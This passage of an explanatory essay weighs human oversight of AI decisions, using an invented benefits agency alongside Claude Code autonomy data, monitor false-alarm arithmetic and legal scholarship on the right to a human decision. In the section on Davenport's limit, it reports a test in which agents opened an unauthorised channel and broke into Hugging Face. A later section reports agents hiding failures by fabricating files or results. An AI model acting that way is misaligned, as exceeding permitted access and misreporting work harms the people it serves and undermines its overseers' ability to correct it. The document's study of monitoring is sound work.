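Claude Code can also ask for approval of a whole plan before it begins. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions, which suggests that they think harder about plans. People often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, though, so the difference doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in plans. At the benefits agency, the equivalent would be an official approving the rule that suspends claims above a score of 70. That official might well ask which payments count towards the score, which a reviewer with two minutes per claim is unlikely to do.

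In Anthropic's own test, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, sessions start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how people supervised Claude Code when it still asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

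Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening. The figures suggest that people who switch off approval don't simply stop paying attention, but they don't show that watching catches as many mistakes as approving, because the study did not count mistakes. By Claude's classification of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these must have prevented harm, but many were routine guidance.

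The rise from 5% to 9% is also hard to interpret. A newcomer who refuses an action at the permission prompt has already stepped in and has less reason to interrupt later. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and these would need more human input however they were supervised. If their turns also contain more actions, they could be interrupting more often per turn but less often per action. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in the study's few months was also an unusually heavy user.

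In the same study, Anthropic also examined the use of its models in other companies' software and found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex. People may therefore be least involved where there are the most mistakes to catch. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible, which limits the damage, though these figures also rely on Claude's judgment.

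Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It sells agents, so it would gain from not having such rules. It also concedes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because programmers can test code before releasing it. A decision on a benefits claim has no comparable test. Checking the decision takes much the same expertise as making it, and it affects the claimant immediately.

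### How many cases to sample

Suppose the benefits agency's monitor misses a fault that affects one claim in 1,000. At 4,000 claims on each of 250 working days, the agency decides a million claims a year, so the fault would hit 1,000 people. If reviewers examine n claims chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is faulty is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

A sample of 500 claims has a 39% chance of including at least one with the fault, so the reviewers would probably see nothing wrong. They need a sample of 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. At 48 minutes per claim, the agency's 20 reviewers would take 15 working days to check that many, and the fault would affect about 60 more people in that time.

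The formula holds only if a reviewer who opens a faulty file recognises the fault. Reviewers may also mistake a single faulty file for an isolated slip, and the chance that the 3,000 claims include at least two faulty ones is only 80%. To have a 95% chance of finding a rarer fault, one that affects one claim in 10,000, the same team would have to examine about 30,000 claims, which would take 150 working days.

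Sampling takes much less work if supervisors know where to look. Suppose 2% of claims involve a lump sum from a former employer, and all the faulty claims are among them. One in 20 of those claims is then faulty, and checking a random 60 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty claim. A single reviewer would need far more than two or three days to check the 60, but the whole team could finish them in a morning. However, someone must first suspect that lump sums are a problem.

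### The queue at the alert desk

Sampling is meant to find faults that the monitor misses, but the monitor's alerts also take up people's time. Suppose the agency's agents exchange a million messages a day, of which 100 are bad. A monitor that detects 90% of bad messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones produces 90 real alerts and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one in 100 of these 10,089 alerts are real. The table compares this monitor with the rates that Anthropic published for the early version of auto mode, and assumes that all 20 reviewers spend their full eight hours on alerts.

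| Monitor | Real alerts | False alerts | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 90 | 9,999 | 57 seconds |
| Auto mode's fast filter alone | 93 | 84,992 | 7 seconds |
| Auto mode's two stages | 83 | 4,000 | 2 minutes 21 seconds |

Rates measured on programming work may not carry over to messages about benefits. But even with the two-stage monitor, each reviewer would have almost exactly as much time per alert as they had per claim when people approved all 4,000 by hand, so the queue would only move from approving claims to reviewing alerts. Brandwine's nurse resembles someone reviewing alerts more than someone approving claims, because false alarms wore the nurse down. For half the alerts to be real, the first monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless message in 11,000.

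Auto mode keeps most alarms away from people by sending them back to the agent. If false alarms occurred at random in 0.4% of checked actions, an agent would take about 5,000 checked actions to reach the 20 blocks at which auto mode brings in the user. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the monitor lacks information about the user's systems, so in practice false alarms probably come in clusters. A programming agent can often get around a false alarm by finding another route, but a payment agent may have no other route, leaving a claimant waiting for money until a person deals with the alarm.

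Supervisors could also handle alerts in groups. If the 10,089 alerts fell into 200 groups, each with a common cause, each reviewer would get ten groups a day, with 48 minutes for each, enough to investigate properly. Grouping works well for 60 suspensions over holiday pay, but it helps much less with a single bad message that the software has filed with 50 harmless ones because they look alike.

### Davenport's limit of ten agents

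Davenport, who has co-written a book on agents, doubts that people can supervise large groups of them. He has no objection to small groups, but he argues that neither one person nor a team can keep track of more than perhaps ten agents. He wants the law to ban large swarms. One of his examples is an OpenAI test in which 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately. Davenport writes that they exchanged 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. At half a minute per item, one person would have needed over 580 hours to read all the messages and files.

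Those who favor supervision reply that nobody should try to follow each agent. In Kazim's version, people set the standards and thresholds, design the escalation paths and answer for failures, while AI monitors watch the agents. The reply is most convincing when the agents are copies of one another. The benefits agency has three kinds of agent, and if it ran 500 copies of each, a supervisor would still have only three sets of instructions to understand. Statistics on 500 identical copies are also more informative than statistics on one.

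This argument is less convincing for the swarm in Davenport's example, which opened a channel nobody had planned for. A monitor that read only the approved channels would have missed those messages, no matter how many it could process. Davenport also cites a Google DeepMind paper that relies on agents to monitor one another but, he reports, describes how to do this as an important unsolved problem. It is difficult partly because a monitor may share the blind spots of the agents it watches.

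Supervisors can meet part of Davenport's objection with permission limits. An agency can cap how many agents run at once and use network rules to keep them off unlogged channels. Davenport's ban would go further by also ruling out large groups whose every message is logged. He and the supervisors disagree about whether an AI monitor can replace a person in reading those logs.

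## The case for keeping people as the deciders

Davenport and his critics disagree about who can catch the errors in a stream of AI decisions. People who want humans to keep making the decisions care about errors too, but many of them also think the state owes a claimant like Ana something that software can't give her, no matter how few mistakes it makes.

The US officials who want people to keep deciding have said little about why. At the conference where Saini called the human the limiting factor, Melody Bell, acting director of an Energy Department business centre, said her side would never "take the human being out of the equation", FedScoop reported. Other parts of her department are less reluctant, and one uses AI in place of a large coding team to speed up emergency reports. Swygert's reason, that Medicare work is too complex, gets weaker as AI gets better at complex work. Her promise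 never to replace humans may also be about jobs, since the Medicare agency could keep all its staff and still let software decide claims.

Ajay Phogat, the adviser at Customs and Border Protection, talked mostly about security and responsibility. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, Will reported, with the adult still responsible for the consequences. That is a reason to hold someone responsible, but Brandwine wants that too and would still drop most approvals. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's AI chief, cited both accuracy and accountability as reasons for human oversight at critical decision points, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Beyond Automation*.

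Legal scholars and AI researchers have worked out at least five reasons in far more detail, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

### A hearing, and reasons from someone who can answer for them

Before an American agency takes away someone's benefits, due process generally requires it to tell them why and let them respond. The law professor Danielle Keats Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), argued that automation was weakening both rights. Some benefits systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind a decision, so nobody could write an informative notice or check the decision afterwards. People who don't know why they lost their benefits are less likely to ask for a hearing, and those who do ask don't know what to dispute. The hearing officer may also assume that the computer is right, a tendency called automation bias. Courts presume that an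 officer is impartial unless she has a conflict of interest, such as a financial stake, and automation bias is not that kind of conflict.

An officer may not know which rules she is defending, because programmers often change a rule when they turn it into code. Colorado's benefits software asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, and the public had no chance to comment on the question beforehand.

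An expert could explain the code at a hearing, but courts would probably refuse to require one. They apply the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, which weighs the cost of an extra safeguard against the claimant's interest and the errors it would prevent. Citron argues that this test gives the wrong result for software if a court looks at one case at a time. Suppose an expert charges $60,000 to find out why the invented benefits agency's fraud agent flags holiday pay. That is far more than the $3,300 Ana stands to lose over three months. But if the same fault affects 1,000 claimants a year, the expert costs $60 per claimant in the first year, and the corrected software protects later claimants at almost no extra cost.

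Citron proposes keeping an audit trail of every rule the software applied, training hearing officers about automation bias, and requiring them to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. She prefers well-built automation where consistency matters more than discretion and doesn't ask for a person to make every first decision, so her article supports a proper human hearing much more strongly than it supports having people make the first decisions.

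Software can now also write the reasons for a decision. Nevada planned to have an AI tool read the hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment-benefit cases and draft a ruling for a human referee to sign, cutting the ruling process from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). A referee who disagrees with the draft has to revise it, and the state's employment department then investigates the discrepancy, so it is easier to agree. Claimants still get a hearing and written reasons, but a referee who spent a few minutes on the draft may not be able to explain why she rejected a claimant's evidence.

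Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture makes the same argument in less legal terms on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface*. He thinks having somebody accountable who helped make the decision is central to the "social covenant" between people. On that view, a signature on a letter has value only if the signer took part in the decision.

### Facts that never reached the data

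Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost out on federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. Eventually one conscientious person looked into the result and found that the check had flagged her by mistake. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil told this story, and Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, calls it perhaps the most powerful illustration of the worry about machine decisions, although he argues against a right to human ones.

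Software that scores claims uses the information its designers chose to collect. They choose what matters for most people, so a fact that matters to only a few may not be on the form. A caseworker can ask a question that nobody planned, such as what Ana's $1,400 was for. She can also notice that a case is unlike anything the people who wrote the rule had in mind, a skill that is harder to teach to a system that learns from past cases.

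Swygert's remark about complexity is part of this argument. Progress in AI could weaken this argument more than any of the others. An AI agent that can read a payslip and write to an employer could also have found out about the holiday pay. People would then keep an advantage only in cases so unusual that the agent wouldn't detect the need to ask.

### Mercy, and judges who could be judged

A rule can give a harsh result even when the decider has all the facts. The rules may allow an exception, such as a hardship waiver, and a claimant can then insist that someone consider it. Mercy goes further, because the official spares somebody a consequence that the law permits.

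Citron thinks agencies should not automate policies that let people plead extenuating circumstances software cannot anticipate, or laws under which an official "may" act. She also worries that agencies will abandon such policies because they are hard to program. A legal-services worker in Massachusetts told her that technology specialists had talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been expensive to automate. Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI to bring a similar shift to the courts, from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, towards "codified justice".

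A system could follow a lenient rule, but somebody has to foresee a hardship before they can write a rule for it. For example, the agency could set its payment agent to write off every overpayment below $200, and claimants would keep the money just as if an official had let them off.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, object to machine judges on the ground that those who judge others should be liable to judgment themselves. A juror in a criminal trial could one day be the defendant, and she decides with that in mind. This makes a verdict part of how citizens govern themselves. An AI system has no such stake, since nobody can send it to prison or cut off its income. The argument is meant to hold even if machines become better than people by every measure of results. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add in *Role-Reversibility,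 AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters for what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things another way. If the point is to restrain cruelty, for example, it may be enough that the legislators who set an AI judge's sentences would be subject to them too. This reply is weaker for mercy in individual cases, which general rules can't supply.

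Role-reversibility is also a demanding standard for the officials who decide now. A juror meets it, and a caseworker probably does too, because she could lose her job and need the same benefit. A border officer who decides on visas does not, because she will never need one to enter her own country. The argument is therefore much stronger for juries than for many of the public decisions that agencies are considering automating.

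### Officials who can refuse

Suppose a minister secretly orders the benefits agency to suspend claims in districts that voted for the opposition. If the agency's 20 reviewers have to carry out the order, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and telling a court or a newspaper, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the minister needs only two engineers to change the payment agent's instructions, the chance falls to about 10%. Both figures hold only if people decide independently. Frightened colleagues would watch one another, and both figures could be much lower.

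Huq acknowledges that relying only on machines makes state power easier to use, and he gives the example of fully automated drones that can kill. If keeping a person in the loop led to fewer strikes without seriously harming the war effort, a state might be obliged to keep one. He also writes that a place for "second-guessing of authority" is particularly attractive in a liberal democracy, but he thinks a state can provide it elsewhere in its political system. Courts and independent inspectors could do some of this second-guessing, although they usually review an order only after it has taken effect.

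One problem with this argument is that the minister doesn't have to send reviewers an order they would recognise as unlawful. If an engineer adds a few points to the risk score for certain postcodes, each reviewer sees an ordinary claim with a high score. All 20 may approve the suspensions in good faith, and adding more reviewers would not solve this. A supervisor looking at suspensions by district would be more likely to notice. An agency that relies on its staff to refuse unlawful orders has to let them see patterns across cases as well as individual files. It also has to accept that people who are free to refuse will sometimes obstruct a lawful policy they dislike.

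### A state that no longer needs its people's work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from one order to the whole state. It describes how AI that improves step by step could slowly displace people without a sudden takeover. People now influence institutions partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the economy and the state need their work and cooperation. The paper argues that both kinds of influence can weaken as AI takes over human labour and thinking.

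The conference paper *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* uses taxes as an example. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented, because it doesn't depend on their earnings. AI could also give that government far more influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against it. The paper makes some proposals but concludes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

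Critics dispute several steps in this argument. A commentary titled *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* doubts that the link between taxation and representation is so crucial. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI is not necessarily a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI system that really shared their interests might give them more effective control of their situation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress, though recent progress has done little to weaken that assumption.

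Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, their argument gives only modest support to human review of individual decisions. In their account, citizens are protected because the state needs them. A law requiring the benefits agency to keep 20 reviewers it would rather replace doesn't make the state depend on anyone. Such a law might still slow the process down, and it would matter more in an army or a police force, where the need for people's cooperation has been the main obstacle to a government using force on its own citizens. But someone persuaded by the tax example should probably worry more about who owns and taxes the AI companies than about whether a person signs Ana's letter.

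### Huq's case for a better machine

In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, which found them at a far lower rate. Huq cites this as an example of public unease about machines. Deciding whether a pipe was defective didn't require giving anyone a hearing, so accuracy was more or less all that mattered to residents drinking the water.

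Huq doubts that accuracy matters less when the decision is about a person. He argues that every machine decision already involves human judgment, because people choose the system's goals and training data. A right to a human decision therefore has to mean that a person considers the case after the machine has classified someone. Huq finds no justification for this right that works in general.

He is unconvinced that people treat claimants with more dignity than machines do. An official may rank a claimant in a hurry, take a dislike to him or go through his failings in front of strangers, and some benefit claimants might find a machine less humiliating. The state does not always give reasons now either. Police officers stop people without explaining why, and the Supreme Court turns away appeals without comment. A machine's designers settle their reasons in advance, which makes it harder to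 invent a reason later to suit a particular person. These are good arguments against forcing everyone to have a hearing, but they matter less if claimants can choose, since someone who dreads the official can decline.

On missing facts, Huq asks who would appeal. Some would be Catherine Taylors, but others, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, would have a good story even though the machine was right to refuse them. Whether people appeal may depend more on their wealth and education than on the merits of their case, and the reviewer has no easy way to tell the honest from the dishonest.

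Huq's objection depends on how often reviewers wrongly grant appeals and how bad each kind of error is. In an invented example, the agency's software refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Of those 50 people, 20 appeal, and reviewers correct 16 of the errors. Of the 950 people it rightly refused, 95 also appeal. If reviewers wrongly side with more than 16 of the 95, the appeals create more errors than they remove. But this treats all errors as equally bad. If leaving an eligible person without income is three times as bad as paying someone ineligible, the appeals do net harm only if reviewers wrongly side with more than 48 of the 95. Huq is right that undeserved payments do harm, since the money could have gone to someone in need. The dispute is about how that harm compares with leaving an eligible person without income.

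Huq also argues that new facts often make no legal difference, because many benefit rules specify exactly which facts count. Ana's case shows the limit of this argument, because the agency's rule on holiday pay is fixed, but the software had no information showing that it applied to her.

In such cases, Huq would fix the data for everybody instead of correcting one file, because case-by-case review can keep a poor system going. But somebody has to find the fault first. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help diagnose a system's faults, and Citron's calculation about the expert depends on one claimant's complaint leading to a repair that helps thousands.

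Huq finds mercy the weakest basis for a right to a human decision, because by definition nobody has a right to mercy. He also doubts that discretion does much good. In 2005, the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. A defender of mercy can answer that judges with discretion may still be kinder on average, but that doesn't help a defendant who is assigned a harsh judge.

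Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry performance standards. Further requirements would cover due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports this approach and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade over time.

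Huq would leave more decisions to people than his conclusion might suggest, because he thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, which covers much of what courts do. But his reason was technical, and he was writing in 2020 about systems that make predictions from past data. Language models can now discuss an ethical dilemma at length. Anyone who excluded machines only because they couldn't handle moral questions has to keep checking whether that is still true, whereas Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's objection would apply however well a machine reasoned.

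### Would an appeal be enough?

*The right to human decision* distinguishes three rights: to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, to opt out and have a person decide, and to exclude machines from certain decisions altogether. The right to contest requires far fewer resources than the other two. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for a right to contest modelled on due process, to work alongside rules for AI systems as a whole.

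| What people are there for | Would a human appeal do? | Must people be more accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| To hear the claimant and give reasons | Yes, if it comes before the harm | No |
| To find missing facts | Partly | Yes |
| To make exceptions or show mercy | Usually | No for mercy, partly for exceptions |
| To be judges who could be judged | Not for criminal guilt | No |
| To refuse unlawful orders | No | No |
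| To keep the state dependent on its people | No | No |

The timing of an appeal matters as much as its existence. Even if Ana gets an excellent hearing, she may already have lost her flat if it comes 60 days after her payments stop. Citron argues that agencies can foresee that their software will make mistakes, so they can offer a hearing before they take something away. For Ana, that would mean delaying the proposed suspension until she has had a chance to speak to someone. The reviewer would also have to reconsider the decision itself, because the software followed its procedure and confirming that would not help her.

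Appeals find missing facts only when somebody has a reason to complain. Ana can explain the $1,400 if her notice mentions it, but not if the notice gives only a score of 82. A claimant in hospital may not open the letter. Nobody appeals a mistake in their favour. If a child-protection system wrongly rates a violent home as safe, the parents won't object and the child probably can't, so a person has to review such cases from the start.

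The same is true of a criminal verdict if Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are right. If a court let a machine convict people and offered a jury only to those who appealed, everyone else would have a verdict from something that could never stand trial itself. It is easier to add mercy after the verdict, for example through a pardon.

An appeal can't stop an unlawful order if the government that gave the order ignores the appeals body. In that case, people can block the order only if it can't be carried out without them. They don't have to decide each case, though. A payments officer who must release the money could refuse as effectively as a reviewer.

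### How much accuracy is worth giving up?

Evidence that machines decide more accurately than people would most weaken the argument about missing facts. That argument requires only that people improve the machine's decisions when they review them, even if they would be less accurate deciding alone. But Huq cites studies in which officials who overrode risk scores made the predictions worse. The argument about exceptions also depends partly on accuracy, because an official who grants a hardship waiver has to judge the hardship correctly.

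The other arguments could still hold if a machine made fewer mistakes than people, but following them would then mean accepting more wrong decisions. If human deciders wrongly refuse 4% of eligible claimants and a machine wrongly refuses 2%, keeping the human deciders means that 20 more of every 1,000 eligible people go without money they should have had. Someone who values being judged by a fellow citizen might accept a similar increase in errors in a criminal trial. It is hard to justify for routine benefit claims, because the agency could use the machine and still give a hearing to everyone it plans to refuse before the decision is final.

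## The case that a human signature is a false safeguard

A hearing protects Ana only if the person holding it can tell when the software is wrong. Several researchers think that most people who sign off on machine decisions can't, and that their signatures mainly make a doubtful system look safe. These researchers want agencies to show that the review works, redesign the job until it does, or do without the software, rather than keep the system and drop the reviewer.

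### Bainbridge's irony

The argument began in industry. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described plants where computers had taken over routine control and human operators stayed on to watch and step in when something went wrong.

Engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to take over when the automation fails. That requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few adjustments. Someone out of practice overshoots, corrects too far, and then can't tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from the correction. The operator also needs a feel for what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get it, but in an emergency there is no time for that. Better automation makes this worse because it fails less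 often and so gives the operator less practice. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, which their successors would never acquire.

After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

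Managers install a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator can't retrace the computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the two disagree, it is unclear which answer to accept.

At the invented benefits agency, a reviewer who joined after the AI agents arrived may never have decided a claim from scratch. She has the authority to reject the fraud agent's answer on Ana's claim, but she may not know what a final payslip looks like. Her job is still easier than the plant operator's, because a claim can usually wait an hour while she looks something up, and she can get information that the software lacks. Checking is impossible in Bainbridge's sense only when the reviewer has the same facts as the machine and worse judgment.

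Bainbridge suggested keeping operators in practice, rather than removing them, by letting them run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or train on a simulator. She also argued that automation should fail obviously, and that if people must check its decisions in detail, it should work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. If a failure would be too fast for people to handle and too serious to accept, and no automatic response is reliable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

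*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response, objects that human factors specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it. A caseworker who breaks her routine to ring Ana's employer is an example of useful variation.

### Green's two flaws

Governments have written human review into many of their rules on algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and papers on risk-scoring tools in American courts and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen stress officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

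Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, they assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't do so reliably. He notes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

This flaw gets harder to fix as software improves. Suppose the benefits agency's software decides 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong, and reviewers correct 12 of the 20. If all errors are equally bad, the reviewers do more good than harm only if they wrongly overturn fewer than 12 of the 980 correct decisions, or about one in 80. If the software gets only two claims in 1,000 wrong and reviewers still correct 60% of its errors, the limit falls to about one in 830.

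The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that a promise of human review reassures the public about systems that nobody should be using and moves responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and that if it does change some, the judge's discretion has not removed the court's worries about errors and due process.

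He similarly argues that if an agency trusts its algorithm only because staff will often overrule it, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This rule is too strict for a tool whose weakness is easy to recognise. If the fraud agent is reliable except on lump sums, and the reviewers know this, frequent overrides on those cases are a sign that review is working, at least until somebody fixes the agent.

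Green proposes making what he calls institutional oversight the main safeguard, in place of human oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing. Some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm, and Green thinks police facial recognition should be one of them. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy independent tests show the algorithm to be. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could decide mostly or entirely alone. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people would decide without it. In mixed cases, people would decide by default and could use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

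Under Green's proposal, the agency would also have to show beforehand that people and the software work well together. It would start with cheap experiments on members of the public, repeat them with the officials who will do the job, and keep monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green bases this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

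One weakness of this proposal is that a test before launch measures reviewers while they still have the skills Bainbridge expected automation to erode. A team could pass that test and fail three years later, so the monitoring matters at least as much. Green also puts the burden of proof on the algorithm, although the human process it would replace may be worse and may never have been tested. Public review can also end the use of systems that work, as when Flint abandoned its tool for finding defective pipes under pressure from residents.

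### Who takes the blame

Even if reviewers catch so little, an institution may still want someone to take the blame when the system fails. Elish (2019) calls a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed, bought or managed it.

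Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a reactor's feedwater. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. A backup supply failed because a maintenance worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

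Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. She objects that they were the ones blamed, although managers had ignored trouble with the pipe for weeks and designers had left out the gauge.

In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system used such small type to show which station was steering that neither helmsman realised the wrong one had control, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). The US Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

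Sometimes the person nearest to the failure deserves part of the blame. Detroit police arrested a man based on a wrong facial-recognition match, and their chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Green agrees that the investigators could have been more thorough. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he was one of the people who chose to use it.

If Ana lost her flat, the benefits agency could truthfully say that a trained officer had approved the suspension, even if the officer had two minutes and saw only a score. The signature is useful to the agency's leaders whether or not it protects claimants, so they have little reason to find out how well the review works.

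### Nine jobs for one reviewer

Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers often add a person without deciding what that person is for. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after an old way of dividing work by listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. The table applies their nine possible roles for a person to Ana's case.

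| Role | What the person is there to do | What the reviewer needs in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or a poor fit with the individual | The payslip and the power to cancel the suspension |
| Resilience | Limit the damage when the system fails | A way to pay claimants without the agents |
| Justificatory | Give reasons | An understanding of why the score was 82 |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | Time to listen to her |
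| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Real control over it |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | A name on the letter |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A delay before the suspension takes effect |
| Warm body | Keep a human job | A job |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | The ability to explain the form and the result |

This list weakens part of Green's case. Evidence that reviewers miss errors is a strong argument against giving them a corrective role, but a reviewer who misses errors may still listen to Ana, or delay the suspension long enough for her to object. The list also helps show when a stated reason for human review hides another. A profession that wants to protect its jobs may say that it is there to catch mistakes, but if that is its purpose, a better algorithm might do it more cheaply.

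Crootof and colleagues want regulators to specify the human's role and then regulate the whole system around it. American railroad rules already do some of this. Designers of certain train-control systems must limit how much information an operator has to process, keep the operator involved for at least 30 minutes at a time and use no more than seven colours on a display. Companies must record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with what happens on the tracks. Such detailed rules are expensive, and the researchers concede that they may be harder to justify where failures don't kill people.

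### How supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent usually has to supervise it as well as do their own work. The record of what the agent did is long, arrives fast and is scattered across its reasoning, tools and messages to other agents.

People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. People also do less of the underlying work and get worse at recognising mistakes in it, and beginners may never learn to recognise them. Brandwine's main complaint about repeated approval was about attention, which a break can restore, but lost skill takes longer to rebuild.

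The evidence for lasting damage is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite what they call initial evidence, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent. They also rely on programmers' own accounts of losing concentration.

Critics of human sign-off also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. A tired reviewer approves a confident summary that she would have questioned when fresh, and the developer counts her approval as a success. Suppose tired reviewers approve 90% of summaries that mention doubts and 97% of those that don't, although both kinds are equally accurate. Training on these approvals pushes the agent to leave the doubts out, even if nobody intends it, and gives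 the next reviewer even less reason to look closely. An agent might also learn which failures reviewers overlook, and researchers have already found agents hiding failures by making up files or results.

Mitchell and colleagues pieced this loop together from separate findings and describe it as potential. An agency could break it by refusing to let its vendor train on reviewers' approvals. Developers are also replacing some human feedback with AI feedback, which should weaken the loop. But Mitchell and colleagues see that change as another reason not to count on human feedback to correct the models.

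Their remedies fall into six groups:

- Friction makes the reviewer think. She records her own view before she sees the agent's, for example, or says what evidence would change her mind.
- Decision design saves her attention for choices that need judgment. Software checks the rest, and she reviews related actions as one batch.
- Behavioural monitoring looks for signs that she has stopped reviewing, such as faster approvals, fewer requests for evidence or missed errors that her employer planted.
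- Training includes regular work without AI, and practice at noticing her own fatigue.
- Scheduling gives her breaks, rotates her between tasks and spreads long jobs across several people.
- Role design means choosing reviewers who know the subject, gain nothing from approving and have no output targets to meet.

Some of these measures conflict. Decision design reduces the number of cases a reviewer sees, so the employer has to make up for the lost practice with training. Monitoring can turn into surveillance of staff, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and it can reward reviewers for appearing careful. If managers question every review that takes under two minutes, some reviewers will wait until two minutes have passed before submitting their decision.

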